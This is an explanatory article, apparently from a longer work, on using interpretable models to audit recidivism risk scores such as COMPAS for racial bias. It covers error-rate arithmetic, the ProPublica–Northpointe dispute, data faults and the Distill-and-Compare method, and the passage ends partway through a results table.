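# Using interpretable models to audit recidivism predictions for bias

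## Risk scores, readable models and what counts as bias

A recidivism risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to offend again after release or sentencing, given as a number or a category such as "low" or "high". Courts, prisons and parole boards use these scores when deciding who waits for trial at home and who leaves prison early. Critics have argued that several scores are racially biased, which is hard to test when a company keeps its formula secret. One proposed remedy is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see how each input changes the prediction.

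To produce a risk score, staff usually collect facts about a person, a formula turns the facts into a total, and cut-offs turn the total into a category. In an invented example from *What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide for practitioners from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, a person scores 6 out of 8, which falls in the "high" category. If 60% of the people who scored 6 in an earlier study went on to reoffend, staff read the score as a 60% risk. That percentage describes the group and doesn't show whether this particular person will reoffend. *Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974), a report from the research unit of the US Board of Parole, compares it to a weather forecast, in which a 60% chance of rain means that it rained on 60% of similar days but doesn't settle whether it will rain today.

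Agencies also define "reoffend" differently. Hoffman and Beck counted any of three events within two years: a new sentence of sixty days or more, a return to prison for breaking the rules of release, or an outstanding warrant for absconding. Prisons in Catalonia, which have used a score called RisCanvi since 2009, count only people who return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years. COMPAS, the commercial American score at the centre of the bias debate, uses re-arrest. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object to re-arrest because an arrest is not a conviction and because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the outcome that the model learned to predict is itself biased, and publishing the full formula won't reveal that bias.

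The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* lists six points at which American agencies use risk scores: pretrial release, jail, prison, the decision to release, parole supervision and probation. Some states also use them in sentencing. Virginia's sentencing commission built a tool in 1995 to help divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison (Yang and Dobbie, 2020, *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*). In Catalonia, the risk level informs decisions on parole and on how strict a prison regime someone serves under, a use that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

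In most of these settings the score is advisory, but Louisiana uses one to decide who can seek parole. Since August 2024, only prisoners rated low risk by a score named TIGER may go before the parole board, according to an investigation by the newsrooms ProPublica and Verite News. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, though some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Most of the inputs, such as work history and age at first arrest, are facts about the past that prisoners can't change, so good conduct in prison does little or nothing to lower the rating. ProPublica later found that the board freed 185 people in the governor's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. The parole overhaul that introduced the TIGER rule also required unanimous board votes and longer clean disciplinary records, so the score can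 account for only part of that fall.

Points tables for parole are decades older than machine learning. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace them to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who published a list of 21 equally weighted factors in 1928. Illinois adopted the list for parole in 1933. The federal parole board was using a nine-item table daily by November 1973.

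### Four forms a person can read

A closed model is one that outsiders cannot read, either because its function is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it as a trade secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Even a score computed with simple arithmetic can therefore be closed. Readable models come in four common forms.

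A **regression with coefficients** multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a logistic regression, the kind that RisCanvi uses, a fixed curve then converts the total into a probability. Take an invented one:

total = −1.5 + 0.3 × (number of prior arrests) + 0.8 (if under 25)

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores −1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −0.1, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 48%. A 40-year-old with the same record scores −0.9, which gives a probability of 29%. Being under 25 raises the score by nearly as much as three extra arrests.

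A **points table**, or scoring system, replaces the decimals with small whole numbers so that a clerk can do the sum by hand. The model predicts reoffending when λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … ≥ γ, where the x's are the inputs, the λ's are the points and γ is the threshold. The federal parole table of 1973 instead gave more points for better prospects, on a scale from 0 to 11. Someone would total 7 with one prior conviction (1 point), no earlier imprisonment (2), a first commitment at nineteen (1), no car theft in the present offence (1), no revoked parole (1), no history of opiates or barbiturates (1), and no school diploma, steady work or family to live with (0 each). In Hoffman and Beck's validation sample of 1,581 released prisoners, 78% of those with 7 points stayed out of serious trouble for two years.

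Hoffman and Beck had practical reasons for such a crude instrument. Earlier comparisons had found that equal weights predicted as well as regression on new samples, and simple addition left less room for clerical error. They also dropped some predictive items on ethical grounds, including arrests that had not led to conviction, and anyone who looks at the table can see and dispute that choice.

A **rule list** is a series of if–then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. For example, if the person has five or more prior arrests, predict re-arrest; otherwise, if the person is under 21 and has at least one prior arrest, predict re-arrest; otherwise, predict no re-arrest. Using the list requires no arithmetic. The drawback is that predictions can change abruptly. In this example, the prediction for a person with one prior arrest switches from re-arrest to no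 re-arrest on their 21st birthday.

An **additive model** draws one curve per input. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, use a version of this form:

total = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Here h₀ is a baseline and each other h is a curve that readers can inspect on a graph. Their version can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and sex. Suppose the baseline is −0.4, the age curve is +0.6 at age 20 and −0.7 at age 60, and the curve for prior arrests rises from −0.5 at none to +0.4 at five, then stays almost flat. A 20-year-old with five arrests gets −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.6, or about 65% using the same conversion as before. The small regression above can't represent the flat part of the arrest curve, because in that model the tenth arrest always adds as much as the first.

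Some models are easier to read than others. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold roughly seven things in mind at once, and prefers models with few terms because a reader can then see how the inputs act together. RisCanvi has 43 inputs, so few people could keep the whole model in mind, though anyone with its coefficients could check each line.

### Imitating, replacing, reading

Auditors use readable models in three different ways, and a finding from one use does not automatically carry over to another.

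When a score is closed, an auditor can train a readable model, called a mimic model, to reproduce its outputs. The mimic model's fidelity is how closely it matches the scores. Tan and colleagues train theirs on what they call audit data, which are records of people with their scores, what they later did, and some or all of the inputs behind the scores. They also train an outcome model on the same records to predict what people did. A reader can then compare the two models to see where the score departs from behaviour.

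A model trained to imitate a risk score can match its outputs without computing them the same way. Rudin gives the example of a closed score that depends on age and criminal history but not on race. Both inputs correlate with race in the records, so a mimic model that includes race as an input could reproduce many of the scores with a rule based on race, while misrepresenting how the original computes them. A mimic can also fail to match some outputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten.

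Rudin would rather replace the closed score with a readable model trained on outcomes. The replacement needs no separate explanation because its formula shows how it makes each prediction. If it predicts as well as the closed score, then the closed score's secrecy or complexity did not make it more accurate. But the replacement is poor evidence about whether the old score was biased, because the two may work differently.

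Other formulas are public, so the auditor can read them. Virginia's pretrial tool has eight inputs, according to Yang and Dobbie. Most concern charges, past convictions and missed court dates, but one is whether the defendant has lived at the same address for a year, and another is whether the defendant had a job when arrested. A defence lawyer can see these two inputs and object that the tool partly measures poverty. But finding out how much they raise one racial group's scores relative to another's requires data about defendants.

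### Counting errors in a table of 100 people

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) defines the usual error measures from a small table that compares predictions with outcomes. The invented table here makes the same comparison for 100 defendants, 50 in group A and 50 in group B.

| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffended | 18 | 4 | 22 |
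| Group A, did not reoffend | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Group B, reoffended | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Group B, did not reoffend | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four measures follow by division.

| Measure | What it divides | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | reoffenders ÷ all people | 36/100 = 36% | 22/50 = 44% | 14/50 = 28% |
| False positive rate | labelled high ÷ all who did not reoffend | 16/64 = 25% | 12/28 = 43% | 4/36 = 11% |
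| False negative rate | labelled low ÷ all who reoffended | 12/36 = 33% | 4/22 = 18% | 8/14 = 57% |
| Positive predictive value | reoffenders ÷ all labelled high | 24/40 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value have different denominators, which are easy to confuse, and much of the public argument about these scores comes from that confusion. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who were labeled high risk. It is the figure that matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. The positive predictive value is the share of people labeled high risk who did reoffend. A judge needs this figure because the judge knows a defendant's label but not whether the defendant will reoffend.

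Calibration extends the judge's concern to every level of the score by requiring that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. The invented score meets this requirement. Among people labelled high risk, 60% reoffended in each group, and among those labelled low risk, 20% did (4 of 20 in group A and 8 of 40 in group B). Yet people in group A who never reoffended were nearly four times as likely to be labelled high risk as non-reoffenders in group B. Chouldechova proved during the dispute over COMPAS that this kind of disparity is not peculiar to the invented numbers. All of these figures also rest on recorded reoffending, so if the police watch group A more closely, its 44% base rate partly reflects the closer policing.

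### Race in the formula and race in the results

People who call a risk score racially biased may mean that the model uses race or a proxy for race, which is a claim about its structure. They may instead mean that the score's labels or error rates differ across racial groups, which depends on both the model and the population being scored.

A rule that doesn't use race can produce a gap in false positive rates in one county and none in another. Suppose the risk labels in the table come from a single rule that labels anyone with three or more prior arrests high risk. In that county, 30 of the 50 people in group A have that many arrests but only 10 of the 50 in group B do, which produces the gap. Suppose that in a second county, 20 of the 50 people in each group have three or more arrests and, as before, 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk reoffend. Each group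 then has 8 false positives among the 32 people who did not reoffend, so the same rule gives both groups a false positive rate of 25%.

The narrowest structural question is whether race is an input, and reading the model answers it. Yang and Dobbie found that none of the common American tools use race as an input. Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive when it built its tool, but left it out because it believed race was "standing in" for things it could not measure, such as deprivation and poor schools. The commission accepted some loss of accuracy as a result.

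Proxies are harder to find by reading a formula, because an input becomes a proxy through its correlation with race in some population, and the formula doesn't show those correlations. Megan Stevenson, the economist who wrote the history of Burgess's table with Cox, told ProPublica that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but police arrest Black users more often. An auditor who sees past drug convictions in a formula has to learn about that disparity from another source. Yang and Dobbie conclude that nearly all the inputs these tools use correlate with race, so removing every proxy would leave little to predict with.

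In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) concludes that inspecting a model's inputs is the wrong test for bias. In simulations of mortgage pricing, she found that excluding race from the inputs does not rule out its influence and that including it can reduce disparities. She wants regulators to measure outcomes instead, and suggests that this approach could also apply to criminal justice.

Yang and Dobbie favour a statistical repair in which the designer includes race when fitting the model, so that the weights on other inputs do not pick up its effect, and then enters the same value of race for everybody when making predictions. In New York City pretrial data, using either of the two versions they tested would have led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than using the common kinds of algorithm. Including race when fitting a model can therefore lead to less harsh treatment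 of Black defendants than leaving it out. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, doubts that such repairs are dependable because, when many inputs are correlated, the fitting procedure's choice among them can be unstable, and the resulting models produce different disparities once everyone has the same value for race.

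## ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores, 2016

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, a company since renamed equivant, which does not disclose the formula. ProPublica's journalists therefore had the scores but not the formula when they tested COMPAS for racial bias. They counted the score's errors by race, then fitted an interpretable model, a logistic regression, to the scores and examined its coefficient for race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) presented both results as evidence that the software was biased against Black people. Northpointe and several academics disputed this conclusion using the same data.

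### The questionnaire, the score and the Broward records

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and some of the answers come from official records. It has 137 questions, none of them about race. A 2018 academic article treated all 137 as inputs to the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this a serious error, saying that most of the questions concern a person's needs and that the company does not use them to predict risk.

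The software gives each pretrial defendant at least three scores, including one for reoffending in general, one for violent reoffending and one for missing court. Each runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica tested the two reoffending scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses data from Broward County, Florida. The journalists chose Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were scored before trial. The journalists matched names and dates of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to an arrest within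 two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court.

### Counting the errors

For the first test, ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The general score then gave these results for Black and white defendants:

| | Labelled low | Labelled medium or high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
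| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders given the higher label, is 44.8% (805/1,795) for Black defendants, nearly twice the 23.5% (349/1,488) for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders given the low label, is higher for white defendants, at 47.7% (461/966) compared with 28.0% (532/1,901) for Black defendants.

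Northpointe objected that merging medium and high scores inflated the false positive rates. Merging does raise the rates, but the racial gap remains without it. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

### How 0.477 became "45 percent"

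Error rates don't take account of differences in age or criminal record. ProPublica's second test tried to do so with a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The thing it predicted was the COMPAS label (low, or medium and above), and these were the main coefficients:

| Fact about the defendant | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.526 |
| Under 25 | +1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| Black | +0.477 |
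| Female | +0.221 |
| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 |
| Reoffended within two years | +0.686 |

The baseline person, for whom every term except the constant is zero, is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge, who did not go on to reoffend. His total is −1.526, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.526), or 17.9%, of a medium or high score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the total is −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, which gives 25.9%. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, hence "45 percent more likely".

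There is an equivalent formula that starts from odds, and the replication in D-Lab's *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* uses it. (D-Lab is a data-science group at the University of California, Berkeley.) Raising e to the power 0.477 gives an odds ratio of 1.61, and then

relative risk = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 1.61 / (0.821 + 0.179 × 1.61) = 1.45

where p₀ is the baseline person's 17.9%. The "77 percent" figure comes from a second regression, on 4,020 people, with the violence score as the thing to predict. There the constant is −2.243 and the coefficient for Black defendants is 0.659, so the probability rises from 9.6% to 17.0%.

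Both percentages depend on the baseline person, which the headline versions leave out. A white man under 25 with five prior offences, who also faces a felony charge and does not reoffend, has a total of −1.526 + 1.308 + 5 × 0.269 = 1.127, for a probability of 75.5%. For a Black man with the same profile, the total is 1.604 and the probability is 83.3%. The race coefficient is still 0.477 and the gap is still about eight percentage points, but the Black man is only 10% more likely to get the higher label. So "Black defendants were 45 percent more likely" is true of one profile, in which higher scores are rare, and overstates the relative difference for people whose age and record already make a higher score likely.

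*Machine Bias* opens by comparing two defendants. COMPAS gave an 8 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 3 to a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted some tools. Two years later, the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for a new theft. In ProPublica's own regression, the woman's age and sex add more to her total (1.53) than her race does (0.48).

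### What the coefficient shows about the formula

COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the positive coefficient for race in ProPublica's regression (0.477) does not mean that COMPAS adds points for being Black. If the regression had contained every input that COMPAS uses, in the right form, the race coefficient would have been zero or close to it. The coefficient therefore reflects inputs that ProPublica left out or measured too coarsely, to the extent that they differ by race.

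A regression can attribute an effect of age to race if it groups ages too broadly. ProPublica put everyone from 25 to 45 into a single band. A formula could ignore race and give the higher label to anyone under 30. If 40% of the Black defendants in that band and 20% of the white defendants are under 30, Black defendants in the band will be twice as likely to get the higher label, and a regression that controls for age with this band will attribute the difference to race. Something similar may have happened in Broward, since later work found that COMPAS scores do not depend linearly on age. Other inputs, such as details of a person's record that a count of prior offences misses, could produce the same effect.

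The finding is still informative, but the regression can't show whether the omitted inputs that raise Black defendants' scores also improve the predictions. If they don't, they are acting as proxies for race in the most objectionable way. If they do, the higher scores correspond to higher rates of recorded reoffending.

ProPublica thought it could, because it had included whether each person later reoffended. Northpointe called this a misspecified "reverse" regression. In their *Federal Probation* reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp were also puzzled that anyone would use reoffending to predict a score that came before it. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the model was meant to look for a link between race and high scores with other differences held constant, not to forecast anything.

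A regression can legitimately control for whether someone reoffended, and it matters little that this happens after the score is assigned. But holding the outcome constant does not hold risk constant. If two people each have a 60% chance of reoffending, one may reoffend and the other may not, and the regression then treats them as different. It groups the one who did not reoffend with non-reoffenders whose risk was only 10%. If one racial group has more people at 60%, its non-reoffenders will have higher scores on average even when every score is accurate. The regression therefore measures something close to what the false positive rate measures, with some adjustment for age and record.

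### The test turned round

Flores and colleagues reversed the regression, predicting re-arrest from age, sex, race and the COMPAS score for 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's files. If COMPAS exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, they should have reoffended less often than white defendants with the same score, but they did not. Without the score in the model, the odds of re-arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants (the resemblance to ProPublica's 45% is a coincidence). With the score included, the ratio was 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. A further term showed almost no difference between the races in how steeply re-arrest rises with the score.

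The raw rates are consistent with this:

| COMPAS label | White defendants re-arrested | Black defendants re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated across race, and the remaining error runs in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica alleged. Among people labelled low risk, Black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants. A major limitation is that any racial bias in arrests also biases this check.

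The same regression did detect miscalibration by sex. At a given score, the odds of re-arrest for women were 0.61 times those for men. ProPublica had also noticed that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sells a separate version of COMPAS for women, which Broward did not use.

Northpointe's own defence relied mainly on the predictive values. Among people labelled medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant about the same thing in both groups. The company also published accuracy curves that were nearly identical for the two races. The standard summary of such a curve is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Flores and colleagues reported an AUC of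 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, and wrote that this lack of difference contradicts ProPublica's conclusions.

Equal AUCs show that COMPAS sorts people about equally well in each group, but they don't rule out inflated scores for one group. A group's AUC depends only on the order of the scores within that group. If Northpointe had added two points to every Black defendant's score, the order among Black defendants would have stayed the same, and so would their AUC. The regression on re-arrest is much better evidence that COMPAS doesn't inflate one group's scores.

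Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation and similar supervision, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is a fair point about the product, but Broward was using the scores on people awaiting trial, so those were the people the errors affected. Their objection to ProPublica's survival model was stronger. ProPublica used the model to compare how much higher the reoffending rate was for high-risk defendants than for low-risk defendants in each racial group. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, and the corresponding figure for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded from a p-value of 0.0574 that the score was "performing differently" by race, but Flores and colleagues would have wanted a p-value nearer 0.001 in a sample of over 10,000 people.

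ProPublica's later, stronger claim that higher-scoring Black defendants were less risky than comparable white defendants contradicts its own model. Among people with high scores, the coefficients imply a reoffending rate about 9% higher for Black defendants. The two ratios compare high-risk people with low-risk people of the same race, and the Black ratio is smaller because low-risk Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate than low-risk white defendants.

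### Why both sides' numbers are right

ProPublica's false positive rates and Northpointe's predictive values come from the same table, and a single identity connects them. Chouldechova published it in 2016. Let p be a group's base rate, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. In a group of N people:

1. pN people reoffend, and the score correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them as higher risk.
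2. Of everyone with that label, a share PPV reoffends and a share 1 − PPV does not. So for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, or pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV in all.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

There are no assumptions here about how the score works. The identity holds for COMPAS, for a points table and for a judge's hunches. With the Broward figures, where the base rates are 0.51 for Black and 0.39 for white defendants, it gives:

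| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Product: false positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found, shown in the first row, follows from the difference in base rates once the label has to mean the same thing for everyone. If both groups had matched the overall figures for the other two rows, a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%, their false positive rates would still have been 42% and 26%.

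Another option is to require equal error rates instead. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, then 67% of Black defendants labelled higher risk would reoffend, compared with only 56% of white defendants given the same label. A judge who treated the label the same way for everyone would then hold white defendants to a stricter standard, which is the kind of complaint Northpointe raised.

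In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result that doesn't require cutting the score into two labels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. No score can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

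Northpointe had accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates. ProPublica denied this and cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score multiplies the odds that a defendant will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows the reverse (59% against 63%). The conclusion makes the mistake Northpointe had described, because it ignores the lower odds from which white defendants start. A higher score raises a white defendant's odds by more, but only to 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59%, compared with 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, or 63%, for a Black defendant.

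These results do not show that COMPAS is fair. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended had a 45% chance of being wrongly labeled higher risk, compared with 23% for a white defendant, and could reasonably object to that difference even though the arithmetic required some gap. The results do mean that the gap is not evidence of a defect in the formula. Much of the dispute then shifts to how far the base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, reflect conduct rather than policing.

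### Faults in the data

The ProPublica files that everyone in this argument used for three years contained a serious mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found it by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica's criminal records stopped on April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people screened after that date who had not reoffended but kept those who had. As a result, the sample included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, almost a third of those in it who had reoffended within two years.

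Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects on the disputed measures are uneven:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

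The false positive rates are unaffected, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend and the mistake added no one to that group. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's is slightly weaker, since the gap in predictive values widens from four percentage points to six, though Black defendants with the higher label still reoffend more often than white defendants with the same label. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues spotted the problem, so their published reoffending rates are also too high.

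Barenstein did not rerun the regression that produced the "45 percent" figure. D-Lab's code draws that regression's sample from the same faulty file, so the sample presumably includes some of the extra reoffenders. Their effect on the result is probably modest, because the regression compares people with the same outcome, and COMPAS gave the higher label to similar shares of the extra reoffenders (62%) and the correctly included ones (63%).

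The file has other oddities. ProPublica left out the last 756 people in its numbered list, for no reason that Barenstein could find, and screenings dip in June and July 2013 without explanation. These oddities matter beyond Broward because many studies have used the dataset to test new definitions of fairness. Bao and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that it is a poor benchmark for that purpose, because pretrial datasets of this kind contain many measurement errors and biases, and because a gain in measured fairness is weak evidence of what would happen to defendants.

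### When the auditor has to guess race

ProPublica had each defendant's recorded race from the sheriff's office. Auditors in other fields often lack this data and guess race from surnames and addresses. The common method combines the racial make-up of people who share a surname with that of the neighbourhood, and some versions add first names. Auditors then use the guess in a regression like ProPublica's as if it were the person's race.

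Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how using proxy race affects the race coefficient. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose registrations include self-reported race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

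Wrong guesses about race should shrink a gap in premiums between racial groups, because they mix the groups. Only 74% of the people the method labelled Black were Black, and most of the rest were white. About 11% of those it labelled white were Black. Averaging the true group differences over these mixtures reduces the gap for Black voters to $1.71. But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression on actual premiums with guessed race, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. For Asian voters, it shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. After adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

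The coefficient is inflated because the wrong guesses aren't random. The method tends to assign people to the largest group where they live, so a Black voter in a mostly white area is likely to be labelled white. The label "Black" then partly identifies a type of neighbourhood, and the coefficient picks up whatever else affects prices there.

Xin and colleagues studied insurance, but they argue that the mixing affects any regression audit that guesses the protected attribute. Recidivism scores seem vulnerable to the neighbourhood problem too, since arrest records depend partly on where police patrol. An auditor who fitted ProPublica's regression with guessed race could get a coefficient well above or below 0.477 from the same scores, and could not tell which without recorded race for some defendants.

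## Distill-and-Compare: a mimic model set beside an outcome model

ProPublica's regression showed that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than white defendants of similar age and record, but it couldn't show whether later arrests justified the difference. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare to address this question by subtracting an outcome model's curves from a mimic model's. A positive difference for a trait means that the score adds more risk for that trait than the recorded outcomes support.

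The auditor needs only audit data. Many other audits change an input and check how the closed model's output changes, but companies that sell risk scores rarely let outsiders do this.

### The procedure

The auditor first checks whether each additional point on the score raises the log-odds of the outcome, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by the same amount everywhere on the scale. With COMPAS, the log-odds of reoffending rise in a nearly straight line with the score. With a score that Chicago's police used to predict involvement in shootings, the share of people involved in a shooting barely changes up to a score of about 350 and then climbs sharply, so a fifty-point difference means little at 200 and a lot at 400. For scores like this one, Tan and colleagues fit a rising curve that converts each score to a log-odds scale, and they train the mimic model on the converted scores. They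 call this rescaling calibration, but it applies the same conversion to everyone, so it doesn't test whether a score means the same thing for each racial group.

Next, the auditor trains the two models. The mimic model learns to reproduce the scores by minimising the average squared error:

mimic loss = (1/T) × Σ (S − Ŝ)²

Here T is the number of people, S is a person's score and Ŝ is the mimic model's estimate of it. The outcome model learns from what each person did, with O = 1 for someone who reoffended, O = 0 for someone who did not, and P for the model's probability of reoffending:

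outcome loss = −(1/T) × Σ [O × log P + (1 − O) × log(1 − P)]

For a person who reoffended, the loss is 0.22 if the model predicted an 80% chance of reoffending and 1.61 if it predicted 20%, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Both models are additive, with a curve for each input and optional terms for pairs of inputs. Tan and colleagues build the curves from many short decision trees, so a curve can bend or jump where the data do. The auditor can subtract one model from the other because they share this additive form. It isn't clear what it would mean to subtract one large decision tree from another, since the two might split on different inputs in a different order.

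The auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's at each value of each input. For example, if the mimic model's age curve is at +0.5 for 25-year-olds and the outcome model's is at +0.2, the difference is +0.3. With the other inputs held fixed, the risk score is then higher for 25-year-olds than their recorded reoffending supports.

Some differences will arise by chance, so Tan and colleagues put a confidence interval around each one. They split the data repeatedly into training, validation and test sets, train both models on every split, and measure how far the curves move. The 95% interval is then

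difference ± 1.96 × √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two curves at that point and C is their covariance. Because both models learn from the same people, an odd sample tends to push both curves the same way, and the covariance term allows for that. With variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.006, the interval is ±0.18. Two separate samples would have a covariance of zero and an interval of ±0.28. Each interval covers a single point on a curve, such as age 50, so an auditor who looks at hundreds of points should expect a few false alarms, although the variance estimate deliberately errs on the wide side.

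### Why the mimic model includes race

Tan and colleagues give race and sex to both models, even when the closed score probably doesn't use them. Without a race input, any racial pattern in the scores would spread thinly over the curves for inputs that correlate with race, where a reader would be unlikely to notice it. With race included, the pattern collects in one curve. (Whether a court's own formula should contain a protected attribute is a separate question.)

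Inputs missing from the data could make the mimic model's race curve deviate from flat, just as they could affect ProPublica's race coefficient. But the outcome model is missing the same inputs, so its race curve includes their effects too.

Suppose a score adds 20 percentage points of risk for unemployment, which isn't in the audit data. Among people of the same age and criminal record, half of group A and a quarter of group B are unemployed. The mimic model will rate group A 5 points higher. If unemployment raises the chance of reoffending by 20 points, the outcome model will also rate group A 5 points higher, and the difference between the two models' gaps will be zero. If unemployment raises it by only 8 points, the outcome model will show a gap of 2 points, and the remaining 3 points arise because the score overweights unemployment, which is more common in group A. A regression on the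 scores alone would show a 5-point gap in both cases.

### Two scores with known contents

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose contents they could check. One was a published points table for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the mimic model 40 inputs. The model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and assigned the other inputs zero weight.

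The other was the Chicago shooting score, for which the police department had released 16 facts about each person and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the eight that the police said they had not used, including race and sex. Those same eight did help the outcome model predict shootings, so the mimic model was tracking the score and not just whatever predicts the outcome.

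These results are good evidence that the method works when the auditor has every input the score uses. That was apparently true in both tests, but auditors of COMPAS don't have all of its inputs.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward County file, which gave them fewer than 7,000 people with both scores and outcomes.

| Input | Scores compared with recorded reoffending |
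|---|---|
| Prior offences | Agree over most of the range |
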